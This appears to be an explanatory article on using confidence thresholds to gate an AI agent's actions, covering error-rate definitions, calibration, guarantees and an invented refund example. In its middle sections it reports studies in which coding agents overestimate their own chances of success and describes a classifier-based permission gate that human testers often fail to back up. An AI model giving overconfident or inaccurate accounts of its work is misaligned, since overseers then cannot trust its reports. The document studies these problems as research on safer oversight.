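# Can a confidence threshold bound the error rate of an AI agent's actions?

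## What the gate does and which error rate it could bound

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that uses software tools to take actions such as running code, editing records, sending messages and moving money. Agents make mistakes, and a mistaken action can take effect before anyone checks it. A common safeguard is a confidence threshold. The operator gives each proposed action a number, called the confidence score, which is higher when the action seems more likely to be right. The agent may act alone only if the score reaches the threshold. Otherwise it stops or asks a person. This rule is called the gate.

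Since the 1950s, researchers have studied classifiers that can decline to answer, a field now called selective classification. Unlike a classifier's wrong label, which has no effect until someone uses it, an agent's error may be a payment that has already been sent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. These estimates are rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see what its customers had built around them.

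### The gate, step by step

The agent reads the situation and proposes a complete action, such as refunding a certain amount on a certain order. Before the action runs, a scoring procedure computes a confidence score, and the gate compares it with the threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the software executes the action. Otherwise, the action waits for a person to decide. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) presents this as a middle way between acting on every answer, which lets every error through, and sending every answer to a reviewer, which limits the agent to the reviewers' pace.

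The gate can refer low-confidence steps to another model instead of a person. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026) passes them to a stronger and more expensive model, and *ReDAct* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with a small model and a large one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a similar mechanism, in which a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

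Confidence scores mostly come from four sources. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives each one a probability, so the operator can average the logarithms of those probabilities over the proposed action. The operator can also prompt the model to state its confidence, or run the agent several times on the same case and measure how often it proposes the same action. Finally, the operator can train a separate scorer on past cases with known outcomes. For this scorer, Alves and Vermeersch favour a small linear classifier that takes the language model's internal state as input.

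Lying between 0 and 1 does not make any of these scores the probability of being right. Token probabilities describe the choice of each token given the tokens before it, and, as Alves and Vermeersch point out, nothing the model computes while generating gives the probability that the whole answer is correct. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, note that the commercial interfaces on which many agents run hide the token probabilities. They also found that two of the agents they tested repeated the identical call in 94 to 96% of resamples, which leaves very little disagreement to measure. Their remedy is to have a second, open model read the same context and to use that model's probabilities for the proposed action. The gate will run on any number, informative or not, so the operator has to test whether a score is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the actions scored 0.9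 are right.

### The refund agent

In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. Staff have labelled 1,000 of the agent's past proposals as right or wrong, and 150 were wrong. The shop did not use these cases to train the confidence score, so it can use them as a calibration set, which is a set of labelled past cases for choosing the threshold. The shop is considering two thresholds on that score, a looser one (A) and a stricter one (B).

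| | Executed refunds | Wrong refunds executed | Right proposals referred | Wrong, as share of all proposals | Wrong, as share of executed refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,000 | 150 | 0 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Threshold A | 600 | 49 | 299 | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Threshold B | 400 | 10 | 460 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The action rate, which the selective classification literature calls coverage, is the share of proposals that the gate lets through. It is 60% under A and 40% under B. B lets through far fewer wrong refunds, but staff have to check 460 proposals that were correct.

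Suppose management wants an error rate of at most 5%. Threshold A lets through 49 wrong refunds, which is 4.9% of the 1,000 proposals but 8.2% of the 600 executed refunds. Whether it meets the target therefore depends on whether the error rate is calculated over all proposals or only over executed refunds.

### Four error rates

The joint error rate is the share of all proposed actions that are both executed and wrong. The executed error rate is the share of executed actions that are wrong. A simple identity connects them:

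executed error rate = joint error rate ÷ action rate

For threshold A, the executed error rate is 0.049 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.082. Since the action rate is at most 1, the executed error rate is never lower than the joint error rate, and the gap widens as the gate becomes stricter. If a gate executes only 50 of 1,000 proposals and all 50 are wrong, the joint error rate is 5% and the executed error rate is 100%.

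Both rates are in use, under various names. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the executed error rate selective risk and the joint error rate generalized risk. Selective risk matters, for example, to a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted, who wants to know how often accepted diagnoses are wrong and has no interest in the rejected cases. The paper argues that the joint rate is the better basis for comparing whole systems, because it counts undetected failures among all incoming cases. According to *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026), the joint rate suits an organisation with a fixed limit on total loss, while the executed rate suits one that wants only low-risk cases to go through. A joint error rate of at most α keeps the expected total loss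 to at most α times the number of proposals.

In the shop, the finance department should probably ask for the joint rate. If 100,000 similar requests arrive in a year, threshold A will lead to about 4,900 wrong refunds, and finance can set aside money to cover them. An auditor who checks the executed refunds will find about one in twelve of them wrong, so a joint rate below 5% would not answer the auditor's question. Where a contract or safety policy uses the phrase "error rate of the agent's actions" without defining it, the executed rate seems the more natural reading, and it is also more demanding.

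Neither rate describes any particular refund. The per-decision error probability is the chance that this action is wrong, given everything known about its situation, and it can be far from the average. In the example, threshold A lets through 200 proposals that threshold B would refer, and 39 of them (19.5%) are wrong. Of the 400 proposals with higher scores, 2.5% are wrong. Threshold A's 8.2% error rate combines both groups, so a clerk who relied on it would badly underestimate the risk of a refund that had only just passed. Even the 19.5% is an average over 200 different requests, and the error probability for any one of them may differ from it.

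How closely an estimated probability of error can be tailored to a single decision depends on the information used to estimate it. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies several language models that debate a question until the system either acts on their answer or refers the question elsewhere. Wang and colleagues estimate how likely the answer is to be correct for debates in a similar state, but by default they describe that state with only two numbers, the leading answer's average probability and its margin over the runner-up. Two debates with the same numbers may still differ in how likely the answer is to be right, and the paper's bound includes an explicit term for the information these numbers omit. A person affected by a single decision, or a clerk deciding whether to overrule the gate, would want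 the probability for that decision, but no useful guarantee at this level is possible in general without further assumptions.

The task failure rate is the share of tasks in which at least one executed step is wrong. It matters to anyone who relies on the finished task. *ReDAct* addresses settings where each action changes the state irreversibly and errors accumulate over the episode, so a low error rate per step may not be enough. The rate per step also doesn't determine the rate per task. Suppose the 1,000 proposals were the steps of 200 five-step tasks. The 49 wrong steps that threshold A executes could fall in 49 different tasks, for a task failure rate of 24.5%, or in only ten, for a rate of 5%. Wu and Lim report steps and tasks separately. On their 100 simulated tasks, with the threshold at 0.5, the fast decision model acted alone 251 times and made 250 valid decisions. All 65 tasks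 that it finished without calling the stronger model succeeded. The one invalid decision was harmless and the agent could recover from it, but it would still count against its task under the strict definition used here.

### Errors on the other side of the gate

All four quantities cover only actions that the agent executes alone, but referred cases can go wrong too. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates the human and the agent together. It defines the combined system's reliability as the action rate times the success rate of executed work, plus the referred share times the success rate of human review. If the shop's reviewers settle 90% of referred requests correctly (an invented figure), threshold A leaves 49 wrong refunds by the agent and about 40 wrong decisions by staff, or 8.9% of all requests. Threshold B leaves 10 and about 60, or 7.0%. Moving from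 A to B cuts the agent's errors by about four fifths and total errors by about one fifth. This comparison assumes that reviewers are equally accurate under both thresholds, which Chatrath and colleagues warn may not hold, because a gate does not refer cases at random.

Human reviewers can do much worse than 90%. In an experiment that Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which a plainly dangerous command replaced one permission prompt. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its product, so the exact figure may not carry over to a shop's refund desk. The decline within sessions may be more informative. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about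 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts, so a gate that refers many actions may tire its reviewers. A bound on the agent's executed errors does not bound the organisation's errors, because reviewers make errors too.

### What counts as an error

So far, "wrong" has meant that staff would have decided differently, but the shop may care more about how harmful an error is and how easily it can be reversed. A refund of the right amount sent to the wrong account is harmful in a way that a refund two euros too high is not, and a store credit is easier to reverse than a bank transfer. A single error rate doesn't measure these differences. Wu and Lim ran a matched experiment on 240 decisions, in which the tempting wrong option was an irreversible action in one half and a request for more information in the other. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.3% and 84.2%, but the decision model made irreversible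 errors in 10.0% of decisions in the first half and 1.7% in the second. Bounding the error rate alone would not capture this difference.

The operator can deal with this by defining the error more narrowly, for instance as "an irreversible payment that was not owed", and setting a separate, lower target for it. The operator can also replace the yes-or-no label with a loss between 0 and 1, which the method of Bai and Jin allows. The shop could measure loss as the overpaid amount divided by the largest permitted refund, and the target would then limit the average loss instead of how often errors occur. A definition can also cover how the agent reached its result. In the clinical audits that Chatrath and colleagues use as their running example, success may require both a correct verdict and a procedure with no disqualifying fault. The operator has to settle the definition before choosing a threshold,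 because changing it changes the labels.

The labels also limit what any guarantee can cover, because statistical methods for setting a threshold use only the label on each past case. Alves and Vermeersch label most of their answers by an automatic rule, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or overlaps with it closely enough. Anything they could prove about their gate would apply only to correctness as defined by that rule. The shop's problem is less visible, because customers who receive too much usually do not complain, so labels based on complaints will miss overpayments. Suppose the labelling process finds only four in five of the wrong refunds that the agent executes. The 49 known errors under threshold A then stand for about 61 actual ones, or 6.1% of proposals, and the gate fails to meet even the easier reading of the 5% target. A bound computed from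 the labels could still be valid for the errors they record.

The gate scores only the actions an agent proposes, so it can't catch omissions, such as failing to propose a refund that the customer is owed. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which most failures were omissions, and they report it as the only setting where the method fails.

### What a guarantee would mean

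The shop's figures describe 1,000 past proposals, but the shop wants to know about future ones. To connect the two, most of the relevant theory assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling past and new cases together would not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that once one knows which values occurred, but not in which order, every order is equally likely.

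Suppose that the shop fixed threshold A before it saw the 1,000 labelled proposals or the next one to arrive, and that 50 of these 1,001 proposals are above the threshold and wrong. Under exchangeability, each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the one that arrived last, so the chance that the new proposal is executed and wrong is 50 in 1,001, or about 5%. This calculation doesn't require knowing how the agent works or where the score comes from, which makes such guarantees attractive for systems that nobody fully understands. It does require the new proposal to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which would no longer hold if the returns policy changed or if a group of fraudsters learned which requests pass.

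The argument also depends on treating all cards alike. An operator who looks through the first 1,000 cards and then picks the threshold that does best on them has treated the last card differently, and must allow for that. Alves and Vermeersch choose thresholds on a validation sample and say that the resulting error rates carry no finite-sample bound. Even a single threshold fixed in advance can, by chance, look better on a sample than it is. If the true joint error rate of threshold A were 5.5%, a sample of 1,000 independent proposals would show 49 or fewer errors more than one time in five.

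A guarantee therefore specifies a target, α, the error rate that the gate must not exceed. Guarantees come in two strengths. Suppose a hundred shops have the same agent and the same kind of customers, and each collects its own calibration set of 1,000 labelled proposals and applies the same procedure with α at 5%. Because the samples differ, the shops end up with different thresholds and different true error rates. Under a marginal guarantee, the chance that a new proposal is executed and wrong is at most 5% when averaged over all the calibration sets the shops might have drawn. Some shops may then run at 7% for as long as they keep their threshold, while others run at 3%, so a marginal guarantee alone doesn't assure a shop that the threshold it installed meets the target.

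The stronger form adds a failure chance, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold computed from that set has a true error rate of at most α. If δ is 10%, we should expect at most about ten of the hundred shops to have a threshold that misses the target. A shop can't tell from its own data whether it is one of them, and δ alone doesn't limit how far above the target its error rate may be. Wang and colleagues allow for the worst case by adding δ to their bound on the joint error rate, and δ divided by the action rate to their bound on the executed error rate. With δ at 3% and an action rate of 77%, as on one of their benchmarks, this adds about 4 percentage points to the executed bound. A stricter gate would lower the action rate, so the same δ would add more.

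The stronger form also needs a stronger assumption. Marginal guarantees require only exchangeability, while Angelopoulos and colleagues give the version for the calibration set in hand under the condition that cases are independent draws from one distribution. The error rate in the sample must approach the true rate as the sample grows, and with exchangeable data it may not. For example, a thousand copies of one randomly drawn proposal are exchangeable, but they provide no more information about the population than a single copy. Real calibration sets can have the same problem to a lesser degree. If a few customers account for many of the 1,000 refund requests, the shop has less evidence than 1,000 independent requests would provide. Chatrath and colleagues recommend computing the confidence bound over customers, or whatever the natural cluster is, instead of over individual cases.

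Let R(t) be the true value of one of the four error rates on future proposals when the threshold is t, with error defined in a way that the labels can record. Is there a procedure that takes any confidence score, a calibration set of n labelled proposals, a target α and a failure chance δ, and returns a threshold t for which R(t) ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ? The procedure must also let through enough actions to make the agent worth running, since a gate that refers everything has a joint error rate of zero. For which of the four error rates can a procedure do this, and under what assumptions about the cases that arrive after launch?

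## Testing whether the confidence score is informative

A threshold-setting procedure may accept any confidence score, but it cannot make an uninformative score useful. If wrong refunds score as high as right ones, no threshold will separate them, and the shop can meet a strict target only by referring nearly everything. Before fixing a threshold, the operator should therefore use labelled cases to check both the score's calibration and its discrimination, which is how well it ranks right actions above wrong ones, because a score can have either without the other.

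### What perfect calibration would give

Let S be the confidence score of a proposed action. The score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value s,

P(right | S = s) = s

The gate executes everything that scores t or more, so the accuracy of the executed actions is an average over all scores from t upwards:

P(right | S ≥ t) = E[S | S ≥ t] ≥ t

The inequality holds because every score in that average is at least t. If the score were perfectly calibrated, the shop could keep the error rate of its executed actions at or below 5% just by setting the threshold at 0.95.

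The actual rate would usually be lower, since most executed refunds score above the threshold. Suppose the refund agent's score were perfectly calibrated and the 1,000 labelled proposals were typical. Of the 200 proposals between thresholds A and B, 80.5% were right, so their average score would be 0.805 and threshold A could be at most 0.805. Someone who knew only the threshold would have to allow for an error rate of at least 19.5% among executed refunds, although the rate under A is 8.2%.

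Calibration also describes only the average accuracy of actions with the same score. Say half of the refunds scored 0.9 are for parcels that the warehouse has scanned back in, and half are for parcels that the customer says never arrived. If the agent is right about 99% of the first kind and 81% of the second, it is right about 90% overall, so the score is calibrated at 0.9. The gate treats both kinds alike, though the agent is wrong nineteen times as often about the second. A score that gave the first kind 0.99 and the second 0.81 would also be calibrated, and would be far more useful.

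### How much error a small calibration error allows

Real scores are never perfectly calibrated. The usual summary of how far they are off is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the score and the accuracy at that score. Writing a(s) for P(right | S = s),

ECE = E|a(S) − S|

A low ECE limits the executed error rate, but less tightly than one might expect. The error rate above the threshold splits into two parts:

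P(wrong | S ≥ t) = E[1 − S | S ≥ t] + E[S − a(S) | S ≥ t]

The first part is at most 1 − t, as before. The second is the average overconfidence among executed actions. In the worst case all of the calibration error in the population lies above the threshold, where it is spread over only a fraction P(S ≥ t) of the cases. Hence

P(wrong | S ≥ t) ≤ (1 − t) + ECE / P(S ≥ t)

The bound divides the ECE by the action rate, so it loosens as the agent acts less often. With a threshold of 0.99, an action rate of 10% and an ECE of 0.02, which most people would call excellent, the bound is 0.01 + 0.02/0.10, or 21% errors among executed actions, rather than the 1% implied by the threshold. The error rate can reach this bound. For example, if the top tenth of proposals all score 0.99 but only 79% of them are right, and the score is perfectly calibrated on the rest, the ECE is 0.02 and 21% of executed actions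 are errors.

Multiplying the bound by the action rate shows that the joint error rate is at most (1 − t) × P(S ≥ t) + ECE, or 2.1% in this example. A small ECE therefore limits the share of all proposals that are executed and wrong much more tightly than it limits the share of executed proposals that are wrong.

The bound also requires the true ECE, which nobody can observe. In practice, the analyst sorts cases into bins by score, takes the absolute gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Alves and Vermeersch use ten bins of equal width, which is common. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out, so binning can only hide calibration error. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1 holds equal numbers of proposals scored 0.92, all of them right, and 0.98, of which 90% are right. The average score and the accuracy are both 95%,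 so the bin's measured gap is zero. But a gate with its threshold at 0.98 would have an executed error rate of 10%, instead of the 2% expected from the score.

Small samples push the estimate upward, because a bin with twenty cases will show some gap by chance even when the score is perfectly calibrated. A reported ECE may therefore be too low or too high. The cancelling within bins does not affect the bound if the threshold falls on a bin edge, because the gate then executes either all the actions in a bin or none of them. But an analyst who puts a bin edge at the threshold could simply count the errors above it.

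### A calibrated score that is useless

Suppose the shop gives every proposal a score of 0.85, the agent's overall accuracy. The score is perfectly calibrated, because 85% of the proposals scored 0.85 are right. But with a threshold at or below 0.85, the shop executes all 1,000 refunds, including 150 errors, and with any higher threshold it executes none.

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does register this defect. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into three terms:

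Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

With ȳ for the overall accuracy, the terms are:

- reliability = E[(S − a(S))²], the calibration error, squared instead of absolute
- resolution = E[(a(S) − ȳ)²], how far the accuracy at each score departs from the overall accuracy
- uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ), which depends on the agent and not on the score.

For the constant score, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Suppose instead that the shop's score takes three values, one for the 400 proposals above threshold B, one for the 200 between the thresholds and one for the 400 below A, each equal to the accuracy in its group (0.975, 0.805 and 0.7475). Reliability is still zero, but resolution is about 0.011, so the Brier score is about 0.117. Although this Brier score is only slightly lower, the shop can use the three-value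 score to cut its executed error rate from 15% to 2.5% while still automating 400 refunds.

The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a more familiar measure of discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It ranges from 0.5 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect ranking. The shop's three-valued score has an AUROC of 0.71.

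Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, compared the constant score with a trained one on real agent data, predicting whether a coding agent's next piece of code would run without an exception. The constant had the lower ECE, 0.008 against 0.024, but the trained score's Brier score was about a fifth lower. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which recalibrated token probabilities for one small coding model working in the Bash command line had an ECE of 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.482, so they ranked successes and failures no better than chance. Choosing by ECE alone would favor them over a competing method with an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.698.

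An operator can also repair poor calibration more easily than poor ranking. With labelled cases, the operator can fit a rising curve that maps each score to the accuracy observed around it. Platt scaling, a common version, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Such a curve can remove most of the calibration error, but it leaves the order of the actions unchanged, so it changes neither the AUROC nor the sets of actions that a threshold could let through. To improve the ranking, the operator needs new information.

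*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) tests both remedies on agents answering GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Rescaling the token probabilities of the agent's last step cut the ECE from 0.424 to 0.139 but left the AUROC at 0.61. A simple classifier trained on 48 features of the token probabilities from the agent's whole run reached an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.706.

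A gate needs discrimination much more than calibration. If the operator sets the threshold by counting errors on labelled cases, only the order of the scores matters, not their values. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability, such as a clerk who sees "0.9" next to a refund, or an operator who sets the threshold at 0.95 because the target error rate is 5%.

### Stated confidence against a trained scorer

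Alves and Vermeersch compared eight confidence scores on the same task. Gemma 2, an open language model from Google with two billion parameters, answered 10,705 questions, and an automatic grader marked 81% of the answers correct. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase in a given passage. The rest came from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

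Their own score comes from the linear classifier on the model's internal state. The classifier has 2,305 parameters, and they trained it on about 75,000 other graded answers. They also trained three classifiers, called metamodels, that use only the text of the passage, question and answer. The other four scores needed no training on these data: the average token probability of the answer, the confidence the model stated along with its answer, the same model's verdict on the answer in a separate call, and the probability from Laya, an open model built to return one for a yes-or-no question. For each score, they looked for the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the accepted answers were correct, an executed error rate of at most 5%.

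| Confidence score | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | Resolution | AUROC | Action rate at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on internal state | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Trained on text, random forest | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| Trained on text, linear | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.056 | 0.80 | 9.0% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
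| Same model as judge | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

Choosing by ECE would have almost reversed the ranking. The stated confidence was among the best calibrated before rescaling, but no threshold on it reached 95% accuracy. It took only eight values across the 10,705 answers, most of them close together, so there were few places to put a threshold. The trained score had three times the calibration error because it was systematically too low, yet it allowed 62.1% of the work to be automated. Of the answers left for review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

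To check whether their thresholds were overfitted to the sample, Alves and Vermeersch chose new ones on nine tenths of the answers and tested them on the remaining tenth. The trained score's share barely changed, at 61.9%. But the linear text classifier, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on the held-out answers, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%.

The comparison somewhat favoured the trained score, which had learned from tens of thousands of labelled answers of the same kind. Its action rate at the same target falls to about a third on question sets it was not trained on. The stated confidence came from a very small model, and a larger one might do better. The authors work for Egen AI, a consultancy that funded the study. Still, larger models also show a gap between their stated confidence and the information in their internal state. *Causal Evidence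 that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, and both appeared to lose information in the internal state.

The table also shows that the AUROC doesn't determine how often an agent can act under a strict gate. The random forest, the linear text classifier and the token probability all have an AUROC of 0.80, yet their action rates at 95% accuracy range from 9.0% to 22.7%. The AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but a strict gate accepts only the highest-scoring answers, and a few wrong answers with very high scores can lower accuracy there without changing the AUROC much.

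Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, traced one way this happens. They used a score that samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning. On a trivia benchmark, the score had an AUROC of 0.84 for a small Qwen model. But for many questions the samples did not differ at all, which gives the highest possible confidence, and no threshold could separate the wrong answers in this group from the right ones because their scores were tied. Adding a classifier trained on correctness labels separated many of them. The models had only three to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may make this kind of error more or less often, but a threshold cannot separate tied cases in any model. An operator should check the highest-scoring cases separately, whatever the AUROC.

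### Coding agents' estimates of their own success

Answering questions about a passage is very different from acting. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repair real software. Agents built on three leading models of the time attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks typically require changes to several files. A second instance of the same model estimated the probability of success. In one condition, it saw only the task and the code before any attempt. In another, it reviewed the finished change. It could read files in both conditions but could not run the benchmark's tests.

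| Model | Actual success | Average prediction on review | ECE on review | AUROC on review (95% interval) | AUROC before the attempt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |

The overconfidence is too large to be due to chance, but the discrimination results are much less certain. With 22 to 35 successes per model, the confidence intervals for the review condition run from slightly worse than chance to moderately useful. Estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks better than those made in review for all three models, even though they were based on less information, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant. For comparison, a standard approximation suggests that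 the shop's 1,000 labelled proposals, with 150 errors, would be enough to estimate its AUROC to within about 0.04.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the change was correct. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a small, plausible fix an 85% chance of success, but the fix failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave the fix 25%. Across the tasks, this prompt lowered the ECE for all three models. For GPT, however, it lowered the estimates by nearly the same amount for good and bad changes (0.11 and 0.12), so the ranking did not improve.

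Platt scaling calibrated the scores far better than the bug-hunting prompt did. It reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. The paper does not report whether the curve was fitted on separate tasks, so 0.01 may understate the calibration error on new tasks. The AUROC is still 0.58. A well-calibrated score that ranks this poorly must stay mostly near the overall success rate of 35%, so a 95% threshold would let through few or no actions.

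Pessimism can also improve the ECE without making the confidence score more informative. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates during the work, GPT's average confidence fell from 67% a quarter of the way through to 47% at three quarters. Its ECE fell to 0.19, lower than with any prompt used on finished work, but confidence had dropped about equally in successful and failed attempts, and the AUROC was 0.53.

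Faulty labels may be part of the problem. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), an OpenAI audit in July 2026 judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks to be broken, some because their instructions were misleading or incomplete. A reasonable solution to such a task can be labelled a failure. If 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken and all 30 were labelled failures, the success rates on the remaining 70 would be 50%, 31% and 39%. The predictions would probably still be too high, but by less. Faulty labels would also tend to pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

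### Newer models do not all err in the same direction

Developers have since replaced all three models in that study, and newer results are less consistent. *AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and their predictions had little to do with their actual scores on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol was also overconfident, with predictions in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than ten points, and predicted 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

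Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, was overconfident by 13 to 15 points. Two models small enough to run on a laptop were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. All three models lowered their predictions on the harder of the two benchmarks, but their predictions fell by less than their success rates did.

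*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of research judgment, includes the newest models in these comparisons. Six models proposed 415 small experiments and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold that the model itself had set. The four models from OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-6 Astra, gave probabilities that were too high, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. The forecasts were still informative, with a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a constant forecast based on how often experiments on the other papers had passed. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the source paper and the experiment descriptions, did about as well as the agent that designed the experiments. These forecasts were about experimental results, and a model may be better or worse at judging its own work.

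So an operator can't assume that a new model will be overconfident, or reuse the old model's correction curve. A curve that lowers GPT-5.5's estimates by 20 points would make Opus 5's estimates worse. The shop would have to test the score again whenever it changed the model behind its agent.

### Training a better score

Other signals can predict an agent's failures better than its stated confidence does. On coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro, Grotov and Malykh found that the agent's stated confidence predicted crashes with an AUROC of 0.57. They trained a score that reached 0.77 using a second, open model's probabilities for the agent's text, as the method of Zhao and colleagues also does. When they used this score to send doubtful code back for replanning, the share of executions that crashed fell from 21% to 15%, but the share of tasks solved also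 fell, from 49% to 44%, partly because the gate sometimes blocked code that would have worked. Code that runs without crashing can still be wrong, so a score trained to predict crashes may do little to catch the errors an operator most wants to avoid.

Confidence can also be estimated from records of earlier work. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) did this by retrieving similar past cases for each new one and using their outcomes. It tested the method on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps where failed attempts often show no obvious errors. The average AUROC across four models rose from 0.72 for stated confidence to 0.86, with no training. The shop could use its 1,000 labelled refunds as the past cases, but it would need a second set of cases to choose the threshold.

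Instead of adding a separate scorer, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself to state better confidence. The agent, built on a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, worked through household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. At every step it stated a confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. Once the outcome Y was known (1 for success, 0 for failure), the training rewarded each step with 1 − (c − Y)², along with terms for format and for the spread of the scores. If the true probability of success, given what the agent has seen, is p, the expected value of the main term is

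1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p. Honest confidence is therefore the best strategy, at least as far as this term is concerned.

With the four versions of the reward, the ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara notes that much of this drop came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but a constant confidence of 5.7% would have scored about 0.054, so the worst of the four versions was no better than a constant by this measure.

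The ranking also improved, but by less. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, against an overall success rate of 20%. Training did not reduce the agent's success at the tasks. The better ranking would help an operator decide which tasks to hand over early, but a gate that executed only the most confident tenth would still be wrong at least a third of the time.

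Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines: recognising which tasks are hard, and telling which of several attempts at the same task will fail. On ALFWorld the gain came from the first ability, and none of the four versions met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance for the second. In TextWorld, another simulation, the agent got better at telling attempts apart, but only in the first few steps, and the gain vanished over the whole episode. If the shop's agent learned as the ALFWorld agent did, its score would identify the kinds of refund request it tends to get wrong, but would be little help in catching an easy request it happened to mishandle.

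## Checking whether the target error rate can be reached

Even with an informative score, there may be no threshold that meets the target, or only one that lets the agent take very few actions. The operator can check this on the labelled cases by drawing a risk-coverage curve, which plots the executed error rate against the action rate for every possible threshold.

### Drawing and reading the curve

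To draw the curve, the operator sorts the labelled cases from highest to lowest score and keeps a running count of errors down the list. After i of the n cases, the action rate is i/n and the executed error rate is the number of errors so far divided by i. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines the curve as the set of these n points. Cases with tied scores have to be included together.

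The refund agent's curve passes through 2.5% at an action rate of 40% (threshold B) and 8.2% at 60% (threshold A), and ends at 15%, where the agent executes everything. For a target of 5%, the shop wants the largest action rate at which the curve is at or below 5%, which must lie between B and A. If the 39 errors between the two thresholds are evenly spaced, the curve crosses 5% after about 469 proposals, so the agent could handle 47% of requests alone. Depending on where those errors fall, that share could be anywhere from 41% to 58%, so the shop needs the full curve, not just these two points.

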